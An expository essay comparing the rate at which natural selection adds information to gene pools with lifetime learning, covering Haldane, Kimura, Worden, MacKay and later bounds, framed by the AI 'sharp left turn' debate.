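# How much information natural selection writes into genomes compared with what a brain learns in a lifetime

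## What is being compared, and why it matters

Animals acquire information about their surroundings in two ways. Natural selection changes a population's genes over many generations, because some individuals leave more offspring than others, and each animal's brain learns within a single lifetime. Both kinds of information can be measured in bits, the unit used in information theory, which Claude Shannon set out in 1948 as a mathematics of communication. One can therefore ask how much faster a brain learns than its species evolves. The answer bears on a puzzle about human history and a dispute about artificial intelligence.

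The puzzle is that human abilities grew enormously in a period when human genes changed little. Ten thousand years ago some human groups were taking up farming, and their descendants have walked on the moon. Genes did change over those ten millennia, and Akbari, Perry and colleagues (2026) looked for traces of selection in *Ancient DNA reveals pervasive directional selection across West Eurasia*. *Ancient DNA reveals that natural selection has upregulated the immune system* reports their count as 479 independent genetic variants with a better than 99% probability of positive selection, with immune traits prominent among them. Colbran, Terhorst and Mathieson (2026), in *Global patterns of natural selection inferred using ancient DNA*, tested 7,244 individuals from five world regions and identified 31 signals significant across the whole genome, so the count depends heavily on the data and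 the test. Both numbers look small compared with the growth in human abilities, but that is a judgement, and quantifying it takes some work.

Some researchers infer from this history that training an AI model might produce a system that gains abilities faster than training can supply them. Selection shaped the brain, whose own learning then ran far ahead of anything selection was adding, and training also shapes a system, by adjusting its weights (the numbers inside a neural network). In *A central AI alignment problem* (2022), Nate Soares named the moment when an AI system's abilities suddenly extend far beyond its training, but its good behaviour does not, the "sharp left turn". Soares points out that humanity reached the moon without many generations of selection for rocket engineers. Quintin Pope's *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) instead explains the rise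 in human abilities by the gap between the two rates. It argues that brains had always learned vastly faster than genes changed, and that human abilities took off once culture began to preserve some of the learning that had been lost when people died. If so, the mere fact that evolution built a learner is little help in predicting what AI will do, and the size of the gap matters a great deal.

Both readings compare an outer loop, the slower process that shapes a learner, with an inner loop, the learning the learner then does itself. For brains, the outer loop is natural selection. The *selection rate* is the number of bits selection adds to a population's genes per generation, and *lifetime learning* is the number of bits one brain acquires and keeps between birth and death. The *bandwidth ratio* is lifetime learning divided by the selection rate.

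### Genes and what changes them

According to the *Talking Glossary of Genomic and Genetic Terms* (2022) from the US National Human Genome Research Institute, a gene is the basic unit of inheritance, and humans have about 20,000 that code for proteins. An allele is one of the versions of the DNA at a given place in the genome. A gene pool is all the genes in a reproducing population, with all their alleles. A generation is one round of reproduction, which takes about 20 to 30 years in people.

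In the usual mathematical sense, fitness is the number of offspring that a type leaves per parent. Biologists mean the expected number, because the actual number depends partly on luck, as *Redefining Fitness* (Bettencourt, Grandison and Kemp, 2025) illustrates with butterflies. A bird may happen to eat a well-camouflaged butterfly before it breeds, and a conspicuous one may survive by luck, but nobody would call the conspicuous one better adapted.

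Three other processes alter or reshuffle the gene pool. Mutation is a change in the DNA sequence, which offspring can inherit if it occurs in an egg or sperm cell. Drift is random fluctuation in how common an allele is, and it is strongest in small populations. Recombination is the exchange of DNA between paired chromosomes when eggs and sperm form, which puts existing alleles into new combinations.

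### Bits and KL divergence

One bit is the information needed to answer a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Suppose a gene has two alleles, A and B, and each makes up half of the gene pool. Someone who draws a copy at random and looks at it gains one bit. If selection later replaces every B with A, every draw gives A, so selection has put that one bit of information into the gene pool.

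The Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence, extends this to changes that stop short of a complete takeover. It measures how far one probability distribution departs from another:

KL divergence = sum over all types of: new share × log₂(new share ÷ old share)

When A goes from 50% to 100%, the sum is 1 × log₂(2), which is 1 bit. (B's new share is zero, and by convention a type with zero share adds nothing to the sum.) When A goes from 25% to 100%, the sum is log₂(4), or 2 bits, because the result was less likely at the start. Baez (2022), in *Information Theory in Population Dynamics*, likewise gets 1 bit when a coin lands heads and the observer thought it was fair, and 2 bits when the observer gave heads a 25% chance. Natural logarithms give the answer in nats, and one nat is about 1.44 bits.

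The KL divergence can also be understood in terms of codes, an interpretation that Frank (2012) applies to populations in *Natural selection. V. How to read the fundamental equations of evolutionary change*. An efficient code gives short labels to common types and long labels to rare ones. The KL divergence is the average number of extra bits per individual needed to describe the new population in a code designed for the old one.

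### One generation of selection

In the simplest model, each individual produces copies of itself and nothing else intervenes. Selection then follows a single rule, which mathematicians call the replicator equation:

new share = old share × fitness ÷ mean fitness

Dividing by mean fitness keeps the shares adding up to one. If two types are present in equal numbers, with fitness 1.2 and 1.0, mean fitness is 1.1.

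| Type | Old share | Fitness | Old share × fitness | New share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.50 | 1.2 | 0.60 | 0.545 |
| B | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.50 | 0.455 |

A 20% advantage, which is large for natural populations, moves A from 50% to 54.5%. The KL divergence is 0.545 × log₂(0.545 ÷ 0.5) + 0.455 × log₂(0.455 ÷ 0.5), or about 0.006 bits, roughly 1/170 of a yes-or-no question. *Selection As Noisy Channel* shows that for small differences in fitness, the gain in nats is about half the variance of the logarithm of fitness, so it shrinks with the square of the advantage. A 1% advantage in the same 50:50 population yields about 0.00002 bits.

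The rule has the form of Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise beliefs given evidence. A reasoner starts with a probability for each hypothesis (the prior), multiplies it by the probability of the evidence under that hypothesis (the likelihood), and divides by the total so that the revised probabilities (the posterior) add up to one. Someone who thinks two hypotheses equally probable, and then sees evidence 1.2 times as probable under one as under the other, ends at 54.5% and 45.5%. Replacing hypotheses with types, probabilities with shares, and likelihood with fitness gives the replicator equation. Harper (2009), in *The Replicator Equation as an Inference Dynamic*, and Shalizi (2009), in *Dynamics of Bayesian Updating with Dependent Data and Misspecified Models*, noticed the match independently.

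The match gives some sense of what the information is about. Bettencourt and colleagues treat each type as a built-in forecast of its environment. In one of their examples, the environment has two states and each of two types suits a different one. A type has fitness 2 in the state it suits and 0.5 in the other, which amounts to a forecast of four to one in favor of the state it suits. One generation in either state takes a 50:50 population to 80:20, a gain of 0.28 bits. Over a long run, the type whose forecast is closest to the true frequencies of the states grows fastest.

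It is unclear how far the analogy holds. Frank wrote in 2012 that, as then developed, it offered "little more than a match of labels" between two theories. Harper observes that Bayesian updating is only a special case of the replicator equation, since a type's fitness can depend on which other types are present, whereas a likelihood does not depend on how probable the rival hypotheses are. The match is exact only for pure selection in an infinite population. In *Evolution as a Process of Causal Inference*, Iacovacci (2026) says that mutation breaks the match and proposes treating each mutation as a small natural experiment, with the unmutated parent as the control.

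These objections do not change the bit count, because the KL divergence depends only on the shares before and after selection, whether or not selection counts as reasoning. They do limit what the count means for humans. Humans reproduce sexually, and recombination breaks up their genomes in every generation, so one has to follow the shares of alleles rather than whole genomes.

The choice of interval matters more than the choice of philosophy. If the 20% advantage persists, A's share passes 99% in the 26th generation. By then the gene pool is 0.93 bits from where it began, an average of 0.036 bits per generation, compared with the ceiling of about one bit set by a classical argument. Yet the 26 one-generation divergences add up to less than 0.07 bits. For small shifts, the KL divergence grows with the square of the shift, so ten short steps add up to only about a tenth of the divergence of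 one long step that produces the same total shift. Baez puts the paradox this way: "To first order, you're never learning anything." A selection rate in bits per generation therefore means little unless we know whether it compares each generation with its parents or the end of a long stretch with the beginning. The second comparison is closer to what people usually mean when they ask how much selection has added to a genome.

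### Four quantities that share the name "bandwidth"

The brain's side of the ratio is ambiguous in similar ways, and writers who use "bandwidth" for evolution or learning may mean any of four quantities.

| Quantity | In natural selection | In a brain |
|---|---|---|
| Raw input | All differences in survival and reproduction, whatever their cause | All signals that arrive from the senses |
| Number of updates | Generations, each of which shifts the gene pool once | Separate steps of learning |
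| Information retained | Bits by which the gene pool has lastingly changed | Bits still in the brain at a later date |
| Useful information retained | The part of that change that fits organisms to their environment | The part that improves what the person can do |

Genomes and brains both retain less information than they receive, often much less. When lightning kills a childless person, the death adds to the differences in reproduction but provides almost no information about which genes are beneficial. *Natural Selection Maximizes Fisher Information* (Frank, 2009) likens differential reproduction to a measurement of the environment, and stresses that heredity passes only a fraction of the information it captures to the next generation. Similarly, most of what reaches the retina in an afternoon has left no trace in the brain by evening.

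Counting updates is attractive because it doesn't require knowing what any update contains. Pope assumes two brain updates per second over a 20-year generation, which gives about 1.2 billion updates per person in the time selection takes to make one. This count does not measure bits. A single generation of selection added 0.28 bits in one of the examples above and 0.00002 in another, and a learning step may store a lot of information or none.

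Updates can also cancel. If the environment reverses after one generation, so that B now has fitness 1.2 and A has 1.0, the shares return to exactly 50:50. Each of the two generations has a KL divergence of 0.006 bits from its parents, but the gene pool has retained no information from either update. Something similar happens when a brain learns a new password every month and forgets the old one.

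Usefulness is the hardest of the four to measure, because the KL divergence counts any change in shares, including changes due to chance. The standard model of drift, which *Selection As Noisy Channel* describes, treats each new generation as a random sample from the old one. In a population with only 100 copies of a gene, split evenly between two alleles of equal fitness, sampling alone typically moves the shares by about 5 percentage points per generation. The average divergence is then about 0.007 bits, slightly more than the 20% advantage produced, and none of it is information about the environment. Frank's 2012 paper makes a corresponding distinction between encoding and meaning. Bits measure how much more predictable something has become, but "predictability is always predictability about something", and no universal formula determines what the predictability is about.

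Dividing a brain's raw input by the information a gene pool retains gives an enormous ratio, but much of it comes from the mismatch between the two measures. The bandwidth ratio compares the information a brain retains with the information a gene pool retains. From here on, each figure has a label showing which of the four quantities it measures.

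## The classical limit of about one bit per generation

J. B. S. Haldane's 1957 paper *The Cost of Natural Selection*, reprinted in *Selected Genetic Papers of J.B.S. Haldane* (1990), opens with a problem in cattle breeding. A breeder cannot cull even half the cows in each generation and still maintain the herd, though very few cows may have all the qualities the breeder wants. The same limit applies in the wild, because selection changes a population only when some types leave fewer offspring than others, and a species that loses too many offspring dies out.

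Haldane's example was the peppered moth in industrial England, where soot had blackened the tree trunks and made pale moths easy for birds to find. Predation could halve the pale moths' share of the population in a single day. If ten other independently inherited traits had come under equally strong selection at the same time, only about one in a thousand of the original type would have survived, and the species would presumably have gone extinct. It could well have survived ten such episodes if they had occurred in different centuries.

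### Adding up the cost of one substitution

A substitution is the complete replacement of one allele by another. While it is under way, the population has a genetic load, meaning that its average fitness is below that of its fittest type. Suppose that carriers of allele A have fitness 1 + s, everyone else has fitness 1, and each individual has only one copy of the gene, as bacteria do. If A's share of the gene pool is p, then for small s:

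load in one generation ≈ s × (1 − p)

increase in p in one generation ≈ s × p × (1 − p)

Haldane interpreted the load as the fraction of the population that dies because of selection, and called these losses selective deaths. They include offspring that a less fertile type never has. In an example from *Haldane's Dilemma* (Nelson, 2015), a single carrier has a 1% advantage in a population of 1,000, and selection causes about ten deaths in the first generation.

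Dividing the first line by the second gives the load per unit of increase in p, which is 1/p. The strength of selection, s, has cancelled. Adding up 1/p from the starting share p₀ to 1 gives the total:

cost of one substitution = −ln(p₀)

The total load is the same whether selection is strong and brief or weak and prolonged. Haldane assumed that a typical allele is slightly harmful until the environment changes and makes it useful, and that before the change about 1 in 10,000 individuals carry it. Each carrier has two copies of the gene, usually only one of which is the rare allele, so p₀ is 1 in 20,000. The total load is then ln(20,000), or 9.9 nats. If A has a 1% advantage, it takes about 1,460 generations to reach 99% of the gene pool. With a 0.1% advantage it takes about 14,500 generations, and the load still adds up to 9.9 nats.

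The same substitution adds log₂(20,000), or 14.3 bits, to the gene pool. This is information retained, as defined earlier, and compares the gene pool before and after the substitution. The allele's initial rarity matters most. An allele that starts at a frequency of 1 in 10 has a substitution cost of 2.3 nats and adds 3.3 bits, while one that starts at 1 in 100 million has a cost of 18.4 nats and adds 26.6 bits.

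Animals have two copies of most genes, so the cost depends on how much of the advantage a single copy of A confers. If one copy confers the full advantage, the cost stays at 9.9. It doubles if one copy confers half the advantage, and rises to about 79 if one copy confers a tenth. While A is rare, nearly all its carriers have a single copy, so if one copy helps only a little, A spreads slowly and the population bears almost the full load for longer. The gene pool gains 14.3 bits in each case, so the cost per bit varies widely. Haldane put the usual range of the total cost at 10 to 100 and took 30 as representative.

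### One substitution per 300 generations

To convert this cost into a rate of substitution, Haldane had to decide how much load a species could tolerate. At a cost of 30, one substitution every 300 generations keeps average fitness about 10% below the optimum, since 30 ÷ 300 is 0.1. One every 43 generations would reduce fitness to half the optimum, and one every 7.5 would reduce it to 2%, which he thought hardly compatible with survival. He considered one every 300 generations the most plausible rate. At 14.3 bits per substitution, that gives about 0.05 bits of retained information per generation.

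Haldane checked the figure against the fossil record. If two related species differ at 1,000 genes, they need at least 300,000 generations to diverge, and one survey of fossils had found that a new mammal species took about 500,000 years to form. The agreement is weak evidence, because the 1,000 genes were also a guess. Haldane expected that his conclusions would "probably need drastic revision".

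The estimate later became known as Haldane's dilemma. Nelson estimates that at most 500,000 generations separate humans and chimpanzees from their common ancestor. At one substitution per 300 generations, selection could have produced about 3,300 adaptive differences across both lines of descent, but the two genomes differ at some 30 million fixed positions. In 1968, Motoo Kimura concluded from a similar mismatch that most substitutions are neutral and spread by drift rather than selection, which is now the standard view.

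Matheson, Exposito-Alonso and Masel (2023) point out in *Substitution load revisited* that Haldane assumed the 10% load without evidence and that all later work on the question repeated his figure.

### Kimura's step from load to bits

Seven years before that argument for neutral evolution, Kimura (1961), in *Natural selection as the process of accumulating genetic information in adaptive evolution*, had turned Haldane's cost into a rate of information. The step is easiest to follow in logarithms. Under the replicator equation, each generation multiplies A's share by A's fitness divided by mean fitness. The natural logarithm of that ratio is the load, on the scale Kimura used, so the load in any generation equals the rise in ln(p). From p₀ to 1 the rises add up to −ln(p₀), however strong selection is and even if its strength varies along the way. Converting nats to bits gives:

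bits per generation = load ÷ ln 2

One bit per generation corresponds to a load of 0.69, at which the population's average fitness is half that of its fittest type. Haldane's load of 0.1 corresponds to 0.14 bits. This is three times the 0.05 bits calculated above because Kimura's formula uses the minimum cost, 9.9 for 14.3 bits, while Haldane assumed a cost of 30.

Kimura used a load of 0.199, which gives 0.29 bits per generation. He took that load from his own hypothesis that evolution tends to adjust mutation rates and dominance to minimize the total genetic load, so it too is theoretical. He estimated that, at this rate, the ancestors of today's higher animals had accumulated about 10⁸ bits since the start of the Cambrian, which he dated to 500 million years ago. His total implies about one generation a year, since 500 million generations at 0.29 bits each give 145 million bits. With five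 years per generation, the total would be 29 million bits.

Kimura regarded these bits as both retained and useful, since he equated them with the improved organization of higher animals compared with their Cambrian ancestors. The derivation doesn't establish that, because changes that later cancel out require as many selective deaths as lasting ones. For example, Matheson and colleagues describe selection that fluctuates with the seasons, where many selective deaths only move allele frequencies back and forth around an unchanging average.

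### Worden's limit on visible traits

In 1995 Robert Worden published a limit that depends on the number of offspring and requires no estimate of load. *A Speed Limit for Evolution* (Worden, 2022) restates the limit as about log₂(N/2) bits per generation over the long run for a species with N offspring per mating pair. Two of the N must survive on average to keep the population steady, so selection can pick at most one in every N/2. Four offspring per pair allow one bit, and 16 allow three, an example given on a page of the online forum LessWrong. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, had used this reasoning to argue for a cap on the meaningful information in the human genome, but according to the page, computer simulations did not confirm the mathematics.

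Worden's limit is closely related to Kimura's. Matheson and colleagues recount that Masatoshi Nei and Joseph Felsenstein each showed in 1971 that if every adult has k offspring available for selection to act on, substitutions must be at least −ln(p₀) ÷ ln(k) generations apart, where p₀ is the allele's starting frequency. With Haldane's 10%, k is 1.1, and the minimum spacing for alleles that start at 1 in 10,000 is 97 generations. Dividing the bits per substitution by the minimum spacing gives a limit of log₂(k) bits per generation. This is Worden's formula with k in place of N/2, and also Kimura's formula with a load of ln(k).

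However, Kimura counted information in the gene pool, whereas Worden counts what he calls genetic information in the phenotype, meaning the observable traits of a population. By Worden's measure, a species whose members all have blue eyes has one more bit than a species split evenly between blue and brown. A species whose weights average 50 kg with a standard deviation of 5 kg likewise has one more bit than one with the same average and a standard deviation of 10 kg. DNA can store about two bits per base pair, but Worden sees no simple relation between that capacity and the information in traits.

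Worden's measure depends on how tightly a population clusters. If average weight rose from 50 to 60 kg and the spread stayed at 10 kg, the count would not change, although the KL divergence between the old and new distributions would be about 0.7 bits. Worden's figures therefore describe information retained in traits, and one cannot simply add them to figures for genes.

In practice, Worden expects evolution to run well below the limit. He imagines a new trait, perhaps an organ that lets a fish detect electric fields, that takes 40 bits to specify and raises fitness by 20%. The chance of getting all 40 bits right at random is about one in a trillion, so the trait has to evolve in stages, say ten stages of 4 bits that each raise fitness by 2%. At the start of a stage, one individual in 16 has the right 4 bits by chance. With a 2% advantage, this type needs about 130 generations to grow from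 one sixteenth of the population to half, when the next stage can begin. The ten stages take about 1,300 generations, which gives a rate of about 0.03 bits per generation.

That result follows almost entirely from the 2% advantage. Under Kimura's formula, a population whose best members have that advantage gains at most log₂(1.02), or 0.029 bits per generation. Worden left out the time needed for the right variants to appear, which would slow evolution further. But he also assumed that each stage begins only after the previous one ends, and a trait whose parts could improve at the same time would evolve faster.

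The limit also applies only to long-run averages. Worden gives the example of moles that have lost their eyes but still have the genes for building them. Their descendants could recover eyes within a few generations, and so regain all the information that a complex organ represents.

### How many deaths are selective

Worden's formula gives the maximum, which is reached if every death and every failure to breed depends on genes. Matheson and colleagues remark that a woman cannot easily have more than 20 infants, and 20 per couple would allow 3.3 bits per generation. If only 10% of deaths are selective, as Haldane assumed, the limit is 0.14 bits. These two limits differ mostly because of the share of deaths that are selective.

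Matheson and colleagues describe their study as the first to apply Haldane's argument directly to data. They reanalyzed an experiment in which researchers had grown 517 genotypes of thale cress, a small weed that geneticists often study, under eight combinations of climate, watering and crowding. For each combination, they took the death rate of the best-surviving genotype as unavoidable and counted any deaths above that rate as selective. The selective share of deaths ranged from 8.5% to 95% and was well above Haldane's 10% in six of the eight combinations. The 95% came from crowded, dry pots in Madrid. If nearly all plants of the best genotype survived there, as the best genotype did in most of the combinations, average survival was about a twentieth of the best, and Kimura's formula would allow up to 4.3 bits in that one season.

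That number may not apply to people. The experiment grew genotypes from all over Europe side by side, which may have exaggerated the differences between them, and it protected the plants from many of the accidents that kill wild ones. Matheson and colleagues checked whether closely related pairs of genotypes gave lower selective shares than distant pairs, and found no consistent pattern. They still want data from natural conditions and from less fertile species before concluding that the share is usually high. The share in humans remains an open question, but the experiment leaves no reason to treat 10% as universal.

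Kimura and Crow's *Natural selection and gene substitution* (1969) reports William Feller's argument that the cost of natural selection may be much lower than Haldane calculated, because Haldane neglected changes in population size.

### A test in bacteria

*Natural selection as the process of accumulating adaptive information* (McGee 2021) reports the first direct measurement of the relation between load and information, made in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*. McGee's team used four strains that differed in one gene, *rpoB*, and therefore grew at different rates. The fastest strain carried a green fluorescent marker and the others a red one. They mixed the strains in various combinations and starting proportions, grew them in rich liquid for 36 hours, and counted the cells of each color every four hours. The information gained was the KL divergence between the current mix and the original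 one. The load was the gap between the fastest strain's growth rate and the whole culture's, added up over time.

Under Kimura's relation, the total load and the total information gained should both equal −ln(p₀) once the fastest strain has taken over. McGee also proved that the load should never be smaller than the information gained along the way. But the load sometimes fell below the information, and the two totals did not meet at the end.

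The problem was Kimura's definition of load, which assumes that each type has a constant fitness. Growth rates in the cultures drifted from one interval to the next, even under tight laboratory control. When McGee compared the culture's growth in each interval with the fastest strain's growth in that interval, both predictions held in all nine competitions. McGee calls the corrected quantity *mismatch load*.

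Apart from measurement error, the counts of the two colors of cells were almost bound to fit the corrected relation, because it is close to an arithmetical identity. If one strain grows faster than the culture it lives in, the logarithm of its share rises by exactly the difference in growth. So the experiment confirms that the relation holds in living cells with changing growth rates, but it cannot show how much load a wild population can bear, which is what sets the speed limit.

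Even mismatch load overstates the information selection adds when different conditions suit different types. Suppose that in every generation 60% of individuals land in wet places, which suit type A, and 40% in dry places, which suit type B, and that the two advantages are equally large. Selection will eventually make the whole population type A. After that, selection adds no more information, but individuals in dry places still do worse than type B would there, so the mismatch load grows without limit.

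McGee therefore replaced it with *regret*, a measure from the theory of learning algorithms. Regret is the load a population accumulates minus the load it would have accumulated with the best fixed mix of types from the start. In the wet-and-dry example, regret stops growing once type A has taken over. McGee proved that if selection keeps moving the population toward the same mix, total regret never exceeds the KL divergence between that mix and the starting population, and approaches that divergence in the long run. When a single type is best everywhere, the bound reduces to Haldane's −ln(p₀).

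Regret compares an adapting population with one that was perfectly adapted from the beginning. This also helps answer an old complaint about the word "cost", which is that a population that adapts is better off than one that doesn't. McGee quotes Felsenstein, who wrote in 1971 that the cost arises because "natural selection is less efficient than divine intervention".

### Assumptions behind the limits

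The calculations of Haldane, Kimura and Worden assume that a favored type, once present, spreads deterministically until it has taken over. That is reasonable for an allele with hundreds of copies, but in a population of 10,000 people, who have 20,000 copies of each gene, an allele at a frequency of 1 in 20,000 is a single copy. Chance usually eliminates a new allele, even a beneficial one. By Haldane's approximation from the 1920s, a new allele with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of surviving. Selection also has to keep removing harmful mutations, and *Selection As Noisy Channel* argues that this takes up most of selection's capacity, leaving less for anything new.

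Selection must also be strong compared with drift, the random fluctuation in gene frequencies. The usual threshold is an advantage of about one divided by the effective population size, which is the size of an idealized population with as much drift as the real one. For an effective size of 10,000 the threshold is 0.01%, and chance mostly determines the fate of alleles with much smaller advantages. The classical calculations leave out such alleles, though many of them together might matter a good deal.

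The assumption most open to challenge is that alleles can be counted one at a time and their costs added. Haldane considered whether selecting several at once would reduce the cost. Among a trillion bacteria, one might by chance carry three useful mutations that each occur in 1 in 10,000 cells. Its descendants could take over quickly, but the cost would be ln(10¹²), or 27.6, exactly three times the cost of a single substitution starting from 1 in 10,000.

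This is correct for bacteria that copy themselves whole. In a sexual population, though, individuals carry different combinations of useful alleles, and almost none has all of them. Warren Ewens objected in 1970 that Haldane had measured load against an ideal individual who would practically never exist. Matheson and colleagues work through his alternative, which uses the fittest individual likely to be present. With the same 10% load and a 1% advantage per allele, a substitution could occur about every 20 generations instead of every 300. In their view, this answers Haldane's argument from load, but the limit on the number of offspring, which Nei and Felsenstein derived, still applies.

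Adding up single substitutions also misses information spread thinly across the genome. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022) find that specifying one allele out of two takes a lot of selection, whereas encoding a bit in slight shifts in allele frequency at many places takes little. The physicist David MacKay had argued in 1999 that recombination lifts the limit far above one bit per generation. Worden rejects this conclusion because MacKay assumed that the effects of different genes on fitness simply add up.

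## How recombination and population size raise the limit

MacKay's 1999 model gives an asexual population about one bit per generation, in line with Kimura and Worden. For a sexual population, it gives about √G bits per generation, where G is the number of sites where genomes vary. With 10⁸ such sites, that is on the order of 10,000 bits.

### Why shuffling genes speeds up selection

Each site in MacKay's model has a good state and a bad state, and an individual's fitness is the number of its sites in the good state. Each generation, the population doubles by reproducing, and then the less fit half dies before it can breed.

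Suppose a genome has G = 10,000 sites, each equally likely to start good or bad. Individuals average 5,000 good sites, with a standard deviation of √G ÷ 2, or 50. Removing the lower half of a bell curve raises its average by about 0.8 standard deviations, so one round of selection adds about 40 good sites, bringing the survivors' average to 5,040.

If the survivors reproduce by copying themselves, selection soon runs out of differences to act on. After ten rounds of selection, a population of 1,000 consists almost entirely of copies of the best original genome, which probably had about 5,160 good sites. Further progress then requires new mutations, most of which are harmful in a well-adapted genome.

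In a sexual population, a child takes each site from one parent or the other. Two parents with 5,040 good sites each will have different sets of them, so some of their children inherit more good sites than either parent has, and others fewer. Selection has raised the good state's share at a typical site only from 50% to 50.4%, so nearly all the underlying variation remains, and recombination keeps turning it into differences between individuals. The standard deviation in the number of good sites settles at about 39, and the gain settles at about 31 good sites per generation. The average reaches about 5,320 after ten generations and keeps rising. If the population is large enough not to lose good alleles by chance, almost every site is in the good state after about 250 generations.

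An extra good site is not the same as a bit, however. Killing the less fit half of a population moves it exactly one bit, measured by KL divergence, whether or not it reproduces sexually. Recombination then breaks up some of the favorable combinations, leaving a gain of about half a bit after the first generation. That seems to contradict MacKay's result, and the same discrepancy puzzled Yudkowsky when he discussed the model in 2007.

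This happens because many small steps in the same direction produce a total divergence much larger than the sum of their separate divergences, as in the earlier example of a lasting 20% advantage. After ten generations, the sexual population is about 30 bits from where it began, while the asexual one is 10 bits away and has almost stopped changing. After 250 generations, the sexual population has gained nearly all 10,000 bits, an average of 40 per generation, although selection never moved it more than one bit in a single generation.

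### Worden's objections

Worden argues that MacKay never properly defines information. A string of 10,000 two-state sites can store 10,000 bits whatever states the sites are in, and counting the sites in good states requires an observer who already knows which states are good. A reader commenting on Yudkowsky's *Natural Selection's Speed Limit and Complexity Bound* (2007) similarly complained that, by MacKay's count, a randomly filled 100-megabyte hard drive would contain 50 megabytes of useful information, because half its bits would happen to be right.

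This is a fair objection to counting good sites, but it doesn't apply to the KL divergence, which is zero for a population whose sites are set at random. The average gain over the whole process is still of order √G.

Worden's objection to additive fitness is more serious. A protein works only if it folds correctly, and the effect of each DNA letter on folding depends on the others. The Krebs cycle, a chain of reactions that gives cells energy, needs every one of its enzymes, so he thinks fitness must at least be a product of many terms. The eye and the brain each need many parts that fit together, and a fault in one part can disable the whole organ. Good alleles also have to arise before selection can spread them, and the bad alternatives vastly outnumber them.

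Multiplying fitness effects instead of adding them would not by itself slow adaptation in MacKay's model, because selection there depends only on how individuals rank. A product of factors ranks them exactly as the sum of the factors' logarithms does. The speed depends on whether an allele that is good in one genome is also good in most others. MacKay assumed only that many small changes combine roughly additively, and Worden reports that MacKay got the same fast gains when fitness depended partly on pairs of sites.

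Other kinds of interaction do remove the advantage. Andrews and Salzberg (2004), in *Sexual and Asexual Paradigms in Evolution*, divided the genome into blocks and worked through a case where each block has two sites and contributes to fitness only if both are in the same state. If all four combinations start out equally common, selection favors both kinds of matched pair equally, so neither allele becomes more common. Recombination then splits up the pairs, and according to their equations, all four combinations are equally common again in the next generation. If one allele starts out slightly more common, the imbalance grows, but only by about 1% per generation in a genome of 10,000 sites.

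Real traits often resemble MacKay's model more than Worden allows. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, point to genome-wide association studies, which search for DNA variants that tend to accompany a trait. These studies commonly find that a trait depends on many sites with small effects. A theory dating back to Ronald Fisher in 1918 treats such traits as the sum of very many tiny genetic contributions, and breeders have long used it to predict how a herd or crop will respond to selection.

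But even when genes' effects on a trait add up, their effects on fitness may not, because many traits are best at an intermediate value. Once a population's average height is near the optimum, an allele that adds height helps a short individual and harms a tall one. This kind of interaction prevents MacKay's mechanism from working. Fast gains are therefore most plausible while a population is moving toward a new optimum in a trait with many small genetic causes, and much less plausible for something like Worden's electric-field organ, if its parts are useless separately.

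MacKay also assumed that fitness alone determines who dies. If nine-tenths of the variance in survival came from luck, the gain in the first generation would fall from 40 good sites to about 13, but it would still grow with √G.

MacKay and Worden also disagreed about why their results differed. MacKay thought Worden got a low limit because genes in Worden's model directly determine an individual's chance of having children, without competition from others. Worden calls this a red herring. He accepts that his 1995 derivation was not rigorous. In the discussion of Yudkowsky's post, the programmer Wei Dai quoted a passage from the derivation that offers only "a powerful plausibility argument" that crossing does not break the limit.

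### A bound for any population

Hledík and colleagues proved a limit that doesn't depend on additive fitness and that holds with or without recombination:

bits added per generation ≤ k × N × cost of selection

Their definition of information differs slightly from the one used so far. Suppose a population evolved many times from the same start, sometimes with selection and sometimes with only mutation, drift and recombination. The information is the KL divergence between the distributions of outcomes with and without selection. Drift and mutation add no information by themselves because they operate in both cases. One can make the comparison at three levels.

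| Level | What is compared |
|---|---|
| Population | The shares of all the genotypes in the population |
| Genotype | The genome of one individual picked at random |
| Phenotype | The observable traits of that individual |

The amount of information can't rise from the population level to the genotype level, or from the genotype level to the trait level. Suppose selection keeps two alleles equally common, while drift alone would eventually eliminate one of them, with equal probability for each. The population looks very different in the two cases, so there is information at the population level. But a randomly chosen individual is equally likely to have either allele in both cases, so there is no information at the genotype level. Traits can contain less information than genomes because different genomes can produce the same trait and because the environment also affects traits. A limit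 at the population level therefore also applies to genotypes and traits.

N is the population size, and k is the number of parents that selection chooses for each offspring. The value of k is one for asexual reproduction and two for sexual reproduction when selection acts on both parents.

The cost of selection measures how unequal reproduction is, using the KL divergence between the distribution of parents under selection and under a random draw. If half the population has a 20% advantage, the cost is 0.006 bits, as in the earlier example of one generation of selection. If the less fit half leaves no offspring, the cost is one bit. A genetic load of 10% limits the cost to 0.15 bits.

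The factor kN is the number of parents chosen to produce the next generation in a population of N. Selection can bias every choice, and each choice can add a divergence equal to the cost, so together they can add kN times as much. The classical calculations treated the cost for a single choice as the most that the whole gene pool could gain.

### Why weak selection is more efficient

How close a population gets to this bound depends on the strength of selection at each site. Hledík and colleagues illustrate this with a single copy of a new allele in an asexual population. With 100 individuals and no selection, the allele has a 1% chance of taking over.

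If selection allowed only the carrier to reproduce, the takeover would be certain in one generation. Raising the probability from 1% to 100% adds log₂(100), or 6.6 bits. The cost of selection is also 6.6 bits, because every parent comes from a type that made up 1% of the population. Selection therefore gains one bit per unit of cost, as in the classical limit.

If the allele instead has an advantage of only 0.1%, its chance of taking over rises from 1% to about 1.1%, which adds about 0.00007 bits. The cost, summed over the generations until the allele is lost or universal, is only about a hundredth of that. Selection therefore adds about 100 bits per unit of cost, or N bits in a population of size N.

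The arithmetic of short steps applies here too, with the cost of selection as the length of each step. Strong selection also changes how an allele spreads, for example by speeding it up. Hledík and colleagues point out that this change adds to the cost without adding to the final information.

A single weakly selected site has almost no effect on an organism. The efficiency of weak selection matters only if it acts on very many sites at once, as when a trait depends on small effects across the genome.

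### Six hundred bits per generation

Hledík and colleagues apply their bound to a population about as large as the human effective population size. With k = 2, N = 10,000 and a cost of 0.03:

2 × 10,000 × 0.03 = 600 bits per generation

At 600 bits per generation, selection could write 6 × 10⁸ bits, or 75 megabytes, in a million generations. The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs and can store at most 6 × 10⁹ bits, so selection could in principle have specified a tenth of it in that time. A classical calculation that assumes the same amount of selection allows only 0.03 bits per generation. The two limits differ by a factor of 20,000, so the ratio of the brain's bandwidth to selection's would also differ by that factor depending on which limit is used.

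These are upper limits on retained information at the population level, and Hledík and colleagues think it unlikely that evolution reached 600 bits per generation. Some selection was probably strong, which would have yielded fewer bits for the same variation in fitness. Selection may also have fluctuated and undone earlier changes.

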